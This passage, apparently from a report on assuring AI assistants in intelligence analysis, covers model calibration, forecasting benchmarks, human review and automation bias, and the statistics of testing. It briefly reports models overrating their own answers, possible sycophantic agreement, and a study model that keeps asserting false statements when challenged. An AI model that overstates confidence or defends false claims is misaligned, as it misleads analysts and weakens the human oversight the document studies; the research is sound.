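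An engineer can also ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word. This requires access that suppliers of closed models may not give. It also works badly for a whole paragraph, where the probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as the judgement. Finally, the desk can train a separate estimator, a small statistical model that learns to convert any of these signals into a probability from past judgements with known outcomes.

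Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes several of these signals worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. They sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points, averaged across the six models.

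| Source of the probability | Before post-training | After, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probability of each answer option | 6 | 22 |
| Internal probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Choice from a scale of "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

The models had to rate the wrong options as well as the right one, which penalizes a model that expresses high confidence in everything. They were also fairly small, and forecasting systems built on larger models do far better. But the direction of the result was the same for all four methods, even though post-training made the models more accurate.

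Part of the problem is that models rate their own text as too likely to be true. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, the percentage the model stated was on average 18 points higher than when they presented the same answer as the user's, and its rating on the verbal scale was 27 points higher. The desk could therefore give the drafted judgement to a fresh session as somebody else's text and ask how likely it is to be true. It would also have to check that the model does not agree out of sycophancy.

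Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and receives a reward for correct final answers, adds to the overconfidence because the reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised one small model's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its confidence vary much less between questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, after such training, accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. Repeated sampling would probably overstate confidence too, because a model that has settled on one way of answering will give the same answer more often.

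Developers can repair some of this damage, but they seldom measure it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep harming calibration until evaluations score it. *Position* (2026) describes one such evaluation, in which the model predicts how often it will answer a question correctly and testers compare the prediction with its results over repeated attempts. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that when a model was rewarded for justified confidence, most of its errors came with low stated confidence. This helps intelligence work because an analyst can recheck the judgements that the assistant marks as doubtful. A separate estimator can correct the probabilities without retraining the model, but the desk has to refit the estimator whenever the supplier changes the model.

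Words such as "likely" introduce a further error, because the model has learnt them from novels, weather reports and court judgments as well as from intelligence products. The desk can test how its assistant uses them by asking for a word and a percentage in separate sessions on the same reports, then counting how often the percentage for "likely" falls between 55 and 80. A safer design doesn't let the model choose the word. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) corrects the confidence with a statistical map, then retrieves hedging language to match. The maritime desk has an easier task because ICD 203 supplies the vocabulary, so ordinary software can look up the term for 70 per cent.

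### The Canadian forecasts

An assistant's Brier score means little without a human score to compare it with, and few agencies have one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know how good the forecasts are or in which direction they err.

A Canadian government unit is the best-documented exception. From 2005 to 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts and left them out of the finished reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had outside experts establish what happened, then scored 1,514 forecasts. The Brier score was 0.074:

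0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They made few forecasts between 40 and 60 per cent, so they did not achieve this by hedging. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder and more important questions, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to a professional norm of caution. Managers had reviewed the forecasts, often after consultation with other experts, so the results apply to reviewed forecasts rather than to analysts working alone.

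Mandel and Barnes also tested a correction for the underconfidence:

corrected probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the stated probability and a sets the strength of the correction. With a = 2.2, 75 per cent becomes about 92, and the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The overconfident assistant in the worked example needs the opposite treatment. With a = 0.39, its 90 per cent becomes 70 and a claim of 97 per cent becomes about 79. Mandel and Barnes warn against carrying a correction from one organisation to another, or fitting it to a small set of forecasts.

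Officials who have learnt that their analysts are too cautious may read "likely" as "nearly certain". If an overconfident assistant starts writing the judgements, the same adjustment will add to the assistant's error.

The Canadian score leaves out about 16 per cent of the forecasts, which had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" and "might". It also leaves out about a fifth of the numbered forecasts, which had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes added the unnumbered forecasts at 50 per cent, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. For *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts, could code 2,013 of them, and again found good calibration, good discrimination and underconfidence.

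### Models against experienced forecasters

Models now forecast public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Tests of this have to keep the model from seeing the answers, since it may have read about past events in training or may find a later article when it searches the web. *AI forecasting in 2026* calls earlier claims of superhuman accuracy inconclusive because they relied on questions that had already resolved. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as the research group Epoch AI explains. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

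ForecastBench compares the models with superforecasters, people whom Tetlock's research identified as unusually accurate. It scores forecasts on a Brier Index, where a coin-flipper gets 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. The index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. In April 2026 the superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system 67.9, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) puts the scores at 68.9 and 68.8 by the autumn. Ordinary people averaged 62.8 and general-purpose models without special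 tuning slightly over 61.

The human scores come from 2024, and the institute acknowledges that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable with time. Between April and the autumn, the superforecasters' score fell by two points, twenty times the remaining gap between people and machines, although they had made no new forecasts. The score presumably fell because more questions had resolved and the adjustment had changed.

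Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. It also objects that ForecastBench gives AI systems the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price by August. This second objection matters more for an intelligence agency, because there is no market price for a question such as what a particular ship is carrying.

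The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a more recent comparison. It has ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answer the same new questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. The table shows the score of a team of top bots against the professionals, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

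| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in a separate public contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August.

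The top-ranked forecasting systems are much more elaborate than a chat assistant. Cassi, which led ForecastBench in July, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. If an agency cites Cassi's score in the assurance case for a different assistant, the score doesn't show how well that assistant forecasts.

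The questions also differ from the desk's. Typical questions in the Metaculus spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest time horizons. Brier scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable. The Canadian analysts' 0.074 would be about 73 on the unadjusted Brier Index, but that doesn't show that they forecast better than the superforecasters, because their questions may have been easier.

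### Judgements that nobody can score

Much of an intelligence desk's work concerns facts that someone is hiding, such as what is in a container or why a general was dismissed, and often nobody ever finds out the answer. The Canadian reports contained 3,881 judgements. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, which Mandel and Barnes did not try to score, and another 15 per cent were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". After further exclusions for vague wording and unclear outcomes, they scored 39 per cent of the total, and the rest may well have included the hardest judgements.

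Conditional judgements matter because officials want to know what will happen if they act, for example whether the captain would throw the cargo overboard if the port announced an inspection. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought models were still behind superforecasters in November 2026.

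A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the assistant states, for each of 100 shipments, that controlled parts will reach the buyer with a likelihood of 80 per cent, and that without any warning 80 of them would. Officials act on the pages and stop 40 of those 80. Only 40 deliveries take place, and the Brier score is

0.4 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.40

Without the interventions, the score would have been 0.16. The interventions make an accurate and useful assistant appear worse than a coin-flipper, and a developer who trained it on these outcomes would teach it to stop giving warnings. The desk can reduce the problem by recording which shipments officials acted on and scoring the others separately, though the others will tend to be the cases that looked least serious.

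Analytic confidence has no agreed score. A rating of "moderate confidence" gives nothing to count, whereas a likelihood of 70 per cent implies that about 70 in 100 such judgements are true. The British definition describes confidence as the soundness and *stability* of the basis for a judgement, which suggests a partial test. The desk could record how far each likelihood moves when the next month's reports arrive. If the likelihoods move as much for high-confidence judgements as for low-confidence ones, the ratings give the official no information. An assistant that ignored new reports would do well on this test, so it only works alongside a check that the likelihoods respond to evidence.

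### Substitutes for a score

The desk can't score most of its live judgements, so the closest substitute is to test the assistant on old cases that did resolve, perhaps because inspectors opened the crates or a defector described the programme years later. Testers give the assistant only the reports that analysts had at the time and score its likelihoods against the truth. Famous cases, such as the search for Iraq's weapons, are useless for this because every model has been trained on text that gives the outcome. An agency has an advantage over academic researchers because its files contain resolved cases that never became public. As a further precaution, testers can first ask each question without any reports. If the assistant's likelihoods still score better than the base rate would (how often such things are true in general), it probably learned some of the answers in training.

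Resolved cases are still a biased sample. Secrets that come out may be easier to uncover than secrets that stay hidden, so a good score on resolved cases may overstate the assistant's ability. Some researchers avoid this problem by testing models on simulated worlds. Alexander describes plans at the Forecasting Research Institute to use Freeciv, a strategy game that testers can replay many times from the same position with one thing changed. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also uses forecasts about simulated worlds. Testers can use these simulations to check whether a model handles conditional questions, but not whether it can judge an informant.

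The desk can check whether an assistant's probabilities are consistent without knowing the outcomes. If the assistant gives a 70 per cent chance that the parts are aboard and, in another session, a 45 per cent chance that they are not, the two add up to 115 per cent, so at least one must be wrong. The chance that the ship unloads by Friday can't be higher than the chance that it unloads by the end of the month. Conditional estimates must also fit the overall estimate. If the assistant puts the chance of magnets at 80 per cent if the buyer is a front company and 40 per cent if it isn't, and thinks both cases equally likely, its overall figure should be 60 per cent. The desk can run thousands of these checks on live questions. They can expose errors but can't show that the probabilities are right, since an assistant that answered 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question would pass the first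 check.

Abstention tests measure whether the assistant declines to make a judgement when it lacks the evidence. Testers take old sets of reports and remove everything relevant to the cargo from some of them. The assistant should say that those sets do not settle the question, but it should still answer on the others because, under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 sets lack the decisive reports. An assistant that declines to answer on 38 of those 40 and on 5 of the other 60 is doing well. If it declines on the same 38 but also on 30 of the other 60, it is avoiding hard questions.

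The same test checks both likelihood and confidence if the testers require a numerical likelihood. Without the decisive reports, the likelihood should return to roughly the base rate and the confidence rating should drop to low. If one ship in ten on this route carries controlled parts, and the assistant still gives a likelihood of 70 per cent with moderate confidence, then neither the likelihood nor the confidence rating came from the reports.

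## What human review can and cannot catch

The analyst who reviews a page should catch a likelihood of 70 per cent that the assistant stated without support from the reports. Agencies answer most worries about language models by pointing to this reviewer. Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, said in GovCIO Media's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says* that AI will improve the agency's work if human oversight and decision-making remain at its core. ICD 505 makes staff accountable, which determines who has to answer for an error once it comes to light but doesn't help anyone find it.

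In an assurance case, the claim that human review catches errors needs evidence like any other claim. "An analyst checks every page" is too vague to test. The maritime desk could instead claim that an analyst will find at least 80 per cent of the unsupported statements that would change the official's decision, provided the analyst covers shipping, has all forty reports open and spends at least 30 minutes on each page. If a manager cuts the review to ten minutes, the old test results no longer support the claim.

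### Where a review breaks down

A reviewer has to notice that a statement may be wrong, open the source, compare the two, correct the statement, and report the error to anyone else it affects. If the steps fail independently, a reviewer who completes each step 95 per cent of the time completes all five only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵).

Errors are hard to notice because a wrong statement reads as smoothly as a right one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes people trust a model too much, but found no study that tested this directly. A standard layout may add to the effect by implying that the text has already been vetted, as with the false report about the Chinese ship. Omissions are even harder to notice because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there, a point also made in *For the record*,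 a review of software that writes up medical consultations.

A supervisor may be unable to check AI output against its source, such as an intercepted call, because they lack clearance or don't understand the language. Lack of time is a more common obstacle. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, AI output arrives in seconds, while validating sources and getting approval still take hours or days. This makes checking the slowest part of the work and the obvious place for a manager to save time.

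Comparing a statement with its source takes expertise. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the detail and the least experienced left it in. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found, in a small simulation with about 20 radiology residents, that more training strongly protected residents against a model's wrong estimates.

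Reviewers may leave an error they have noticed if correcting it is inconvenient. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 online workers copied emissions figures from tables in company reports, with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they corrected fewer of the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An intelligence desk should expect the same if its analysts can accept a statement with one click but must fill in a form to change it.

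Reviewers tend to forget to escalate the mistakes they find. If a reviewer fixes a mistake in today's page without reporting it, the same mistake stays in last week's page, which another desk may already have quoted, and whoever wrote the assurance case never hears about it.

### How often professionals accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. On the maritime desk, an analyst might accept "the crates hold ring magnets" without checking enough, or fail to ask whether the ship has already unloaded because the page doesn't mention it.

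Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a situation much like the desk's. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one fixed all four. Ninety per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

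Pathology experts did far better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct estimate to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and a wrong estimate to a correct one 29 times. Time pressure made the errors from harmful changes larger but not more frequent.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the study closest to intelligence work, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and identified each as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public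 in 9.0 per cent. The trials counted include those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, as estimated by the paper's statistical model.

Both groups also failed to switch to correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably inflated, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer. Still, rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as dangerous as accepting an incorrect one. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overruled a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

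The cadets and the pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, while the physicians started from a finished draft. That may explain much of the gap between 7 or 8 per cent and 67 per cent, although the tasks differed in other ways. An analyst who reads the assistant's page before reaching a judgement is in the same position as the physicians.

Some evidence suggests that experts doing their own jobs are fairly resistant to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on realistic tasks, whereas many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. A randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that physicians copied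 a chatbot's assessments into their notes, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot.

Even experts do worse when an AI's advice is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians reviewing cases where an AI gave bad advice were right 62 per cent of the time without the advice and 50 per cent with it. When the AI withheld low-confidence advice, they were right 55 per cent of the time but made more false negatives. An analyst could similarly take a gap in the assistant's output to mean there was nothing to report.

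All these tests contained many more errors than the desk should expect. More than a fifth of the drafts in the physicians' test were faulty, while the desk's limit is one unsupported statement in 100. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the assistant improves. Suppose the error rate falls from four statements in 100 to one, and reviewers, because they now rarely see a mistake, catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 80. In 100 pages of 25 statements each, the assistant would make 25 errors instead of 100, but the number that reviewers miss would fall only from 20 to 15.

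### When a second reviewer helps

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors misses 20 in every 100. A second reviewer who is equally good, and who misses errors independently of the first, will catch 16 of those 20, leaving 4. If both reviewers lack the same report or trust the same misleading phrase, the second may catch almost none of the 20.

Most pairs of reviewers will fall in between. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 80 of every 100 errors, that all reviewers miss a certain number of the same errors, and that their other misses are independent.

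| Errors in 100 that nobody notices | Pass one reviewer | Pass two | Pass three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If ten errors in 100 fall in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, a third reviewer catches one more error. The desk would gain much more from a second reviewer who has something the first lacked, such as the original recording of a call or a different professional background.

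Reviewers share many of their mistakes. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 online participants to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1 per cent of the time. If the participants' errors were independent, a majority vote among five of them would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual votes, which averaged 5.5 ratings each, were right only 80.6 per cent of the time. These participants were not specialists, and analysts who trained together and read the same databases may share even more blind spots.

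### The debate in *Studies in Intelligence*

The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* has published several articles on how AI affects the people who are supposed to check it. The articles give their authors' views, not the agency's. Pfaff (2026), a researcher at the National Intelligence University, is the most worried. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* argues that a language model becomes a "co-author of analytic reasoning" because it affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider. By the time an analyst reviews the result, the model has already influenced what seems worth questioning. A reviewer who checked the maritime page against the forty reports could find every unsupported statement and still not ask whether the ship was a decoy.

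Pfaff's second worry is that models may weaken training. Junior analysts learn judgement by arguing over drafts with their mentors, and a model that supplies the draft may cut those conversations short. Over time, fewer reviewers could have the expertise that review depends on, because someone who has approved many assessments but written none may not know where they tend to go wrong. Pfaff also expects analysts under time pressure to accept AI text uncritically, and models to push them towards mainstream interpretations.

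The article doesn't measure any of this. The studies of physicians and radiology residents support the idea that experience matters, but don't show that using a model erodes it. Pfaff also writes that AI cannot think, and notes that a model will generate the same claim if asked. A model's description of itself is poor evidence, and the claim is hard to reconcile with what current models do. But the argument about framing and mentoring would also hold for a machine that thinks well, perhaps more strongly, because people would have even less reason to challenge the machine.

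To check whether the worry about mentoring is justified, the desk should run a test every year. It could give new and experienced analysts the same faulty pages and compare how many errors they find. If each year's newcomers do worse than the previous year's, the assurance case's claim about review is weakening, even if the software hasn't changed. The desk could also have junior analysts write some pages without the assistant and go through them with a mentor.

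*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin (2026), defines intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they can't observe a foreign government or a missile site themselves. On this definition, unverifiable trust is not new in intelligence. The official who receives the maritime page already depends on work they cannot check. An analyst who uses the assistant delegates part of that work again, and the official may not know which part. The second delegation is easier to defend because the analyst can open the reports and the official cannot, but only if the analyst still opens them.

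Other contributors expect more benefit. Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, suggests that agencies might trust AI with the routine summarising that takes up analysts' time, provided people stay involved. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes a system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to each other. That could get a warning to an official sooner, but the system's designers would have to decide where to pause it for human review. Outside the journal, SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint American and Australian study, expects AI to speed up searching, discovering new data and applying tradecraft.

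The case for the assistant is strong when the analyst would otherwise have time to read only fifteen of the forty reports. A search of all forty may find the one about unloading, which even careful review would miss if nobody had read it. A model can also check drafts, including those written by people. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than the human majority vote.

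Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and sending the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. People were right on 71.3 per cent of those sentences, and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw evidence that the AI had found. But judging by the AI's accuracy figures, slightly more than half of its mistakes were among the sentences it was confident about, which no person would have seen. A desk that sends its analysts the statements on which the AI has low confidence should also send them a random sample of the rest.

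How much time the assistant frees for judgement depends on how much correction its drafts need. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, reports that correcting AI drafts can take up time instead of saving it. The desk should therefore time the whole job, from the official's question to the corrected page.

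### Designs for a better review

The simplest improvement is to show reviewers the source and withhold the model's assessment of its own work. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 online participants check AI answers about three science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants had the full article, some had three passages retrieved by a search program, and others had only an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates.

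| Shown to participants | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

Participants who read the explanations missed most of the errors but were as confident in their judgements as the other participants, so a reviewer's confidence is not evidence of a good review. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check the answer but had instructed that AI to justify it. A desk would recreate this arrangement if it asked the assistant to explain why each of its statements was supported.

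Jain and colleagues tested ten kinds of help. Search results and quotations improved people's judgements, but the AI's verdicts and confidence scores made people rely on it too much. Even the quotations stopped helping as participants gained practice.

The search program in the experiment chose passages by matching the words of the answer, so the retrieved passages could not reveal what the answer had left out, which is a weakness that matters for intelligence. For answers that combined several facts, accuracy was highest with the full article. Analysts should therefore check decisive statements against whole reports, and could use passages for the rest. Neither experiment tested the stricter form of source-first reading, in which people study the reports before they see any draft.

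Forced independent judgement goes further, because the software hides the assistant's page until the analyst has answered the decisive questions. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision first reduced over-reliance, a finding that fits the low rates among cadets and pathologists. However, this method takes up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. A desk could require it for every page that supports a boarding and for one in ten of those supporting a port inspection.

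The desk can test whether any of this works by planting errors and counting how many survive. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model presents eleven false statements and maintains them when challenged, and the researchers count how many end up in the user's summary. Counting errors in the finished text is a good choice for the desk too, because it tests noticing, comparing and correcting together.

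If analysts remove 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent. If they also find eight real errors in the same pages, there were probably about ten, so they missed about two. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the desk should copy them from past mistakes and include dropped caveats and missing reports as well as wrong dates.

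Comparing two reviewers' findings is a poor substitute for planting errors, because the desk has to estimate the total number of errors instead of knowing it in advance. Suppose there are 100 errors, each reviewer finds 80, and 64 are on both lists. A standard estimate of the total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. But if both reviewers find the same 80, the estimate is 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, and the desk wrongly concludes that no errors are left.

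Planting false statements in intelligence is risky, so the software must block a page from leaving the desk until someone has removed every planted error, and must keep such pages out of the database that the assistant searches. No intelligence agency seems to have published results from such a programme.

Labels take less effort, but are probably less effective. Pfaff wants intelligence products to separate the AI's contributions from the analyst's and to describe the prompts. In the West Point experiment, it made no significant difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a human. But they switched nearly twice as often (8.5 per cent of the time compared with 4.6) when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing". Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the advisers described as well tested were no more reliable than the others,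 yet they take the higher rate of switching as a sign of well-calibrated trust.

A label saying that the assistant has passed an assurance case could also make analysts check less. The desk would do better to label each statement with how it has been checked, for example "compared with report 17 by the analyst" or "not yet checked". The software should add the first label only after the analyst has opened report 17, and remove it if anyone later edits the statement.

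## Whether test results hold in live use

The assurance case is a claim about pages the assistant hasn't written yet, but nearly all its evidence comes from tests on old ones. That claim is much wider than a label such as "compared with report 17 by the analyst", which records one check of one sentence. The strength of the test evidence depends on how many pages the testers checked and how closely the tests resembled the desk's real work.

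### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers check n statements and find that the reports support all of them. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies

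(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if testers find no errors in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials give a bound of 1 per cent. Suppose the desk wants no more than one page in 100 to contain an unsupported statement. At about 25 statements per page, the error rate can be no more than about 0.04 per cent per statement. To show this, testers would have to check 3/0.0004 = 7,500 statements without finding an error.

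At 25 statements to a page, that is 300 pages. Testers also need 300 pages if they treat each page as one trial and try to show that at most 1 per cent are faulty. Counting pages is safer because it doesn't assume that statements on the same page fail independently. If a colleague needs an afternoon or two to check a page, the test takes 150 to 300 working days.

The test gets longer if it turns up any errors.

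| Errors found | Upper bound on the rate | Pages needed to show 1% | Statements needed to show 0.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 15,700 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 26,300 |

Even a good assistant will often fail a test that requires 300 pages without an error. If 0.25 per cent of its pages are faulty, a quarter of the permitted rate, it has only a 47 per cent chance of passing. The desk should therefore decide before the test how many pages to check and how many errors to allow. If testers find an error on page 280, change the instructions and get a clean run on the same 300 pages, they have shown only that they fixed that error. They need new pages to measure the error rate.

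Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a failure rate is very low. To show that flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli at NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini in London, published versions of this argument in 1993. Past success is also weaker evidence of future success than people tend to assume. Someone who starts by considering every error rate equally likely, then sees 300 error-free pages, should give only about even odds that the next 300 will all be error-free.

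Bloomfield and Rushby add that for machine learning, testers can cover only a fraction of the possible inputs in any feasible time. For a port inspection, the agency can tolerate enough error that the desk can test as many pages as it needs to. For a boarding, the agency might want at most one seriously wrong page in 10,000, and to show that, the desk would have to test 30,000 pages without finding a serious error.

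### When the trials are not a fair sample

The bound holds only for the kind of material the testers sampled. Suppose routine port traffic makes up 90 per cent of the desk's work and crisis reporting makes up the rest. A test that finds no faults in 300 routine pages puts the routine error rate at 1 per cent or less. If 20 per cent of crisis pages are faulty, the overall rate could still be 2.9 per cent, and about two-thirds of the faulty pages would reach officials during a crisis. The desk therefore needs a separate test of 300 pages for each kind of material.

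Some kinds of report are hard to sample for testing. A supplier can't test its model on classified reports that it isn't allowed to see. Testers who don't read Farsi have to check the model's output against a translation, and will miss whatever the translator lost. Crisis reports contradict each other more than routine ones, and their authors may correct them within hours. Few archives cover enough crises like the next one to supply a test sample of 300.

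An adversary trying to deceive the assistant doesn't choose inputs at random, so a fault that affects one ordinary page in 10,000 can become common once somebody knows how to trigger it. The desk therefore needs people who try to fool the assistant. Their testing will produce a list of tricks that failed, not an error rate. Such testing is rare. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found that researchers had evaluated agent systems only under benign conditions.

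Testers can easily misrepresent even routine work if they ask experts for typical tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might think first of running activities and renting out equipment, while someone at a community centre spends more time on schedules and paperwork. The maritime desk can avoid this problem by drawing requests at random from its own log, including those that analysts abandoned because the answer was poor.

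A test also depends on checkers recognising wrong answers. If they notice only 80 per cent of unsupported statements, they will sometimes pass a faulty set as clean. Finding no errors in 7,500 statements would then give an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on the rate of unsupported statements, instead of 0.04, and the desk would need 9,375 statements to reach 0.04. The desk can estimate the checkers' detection rate by planting errors among the test pages. Judgements are harder to check because the truth about a cargo may never come out.

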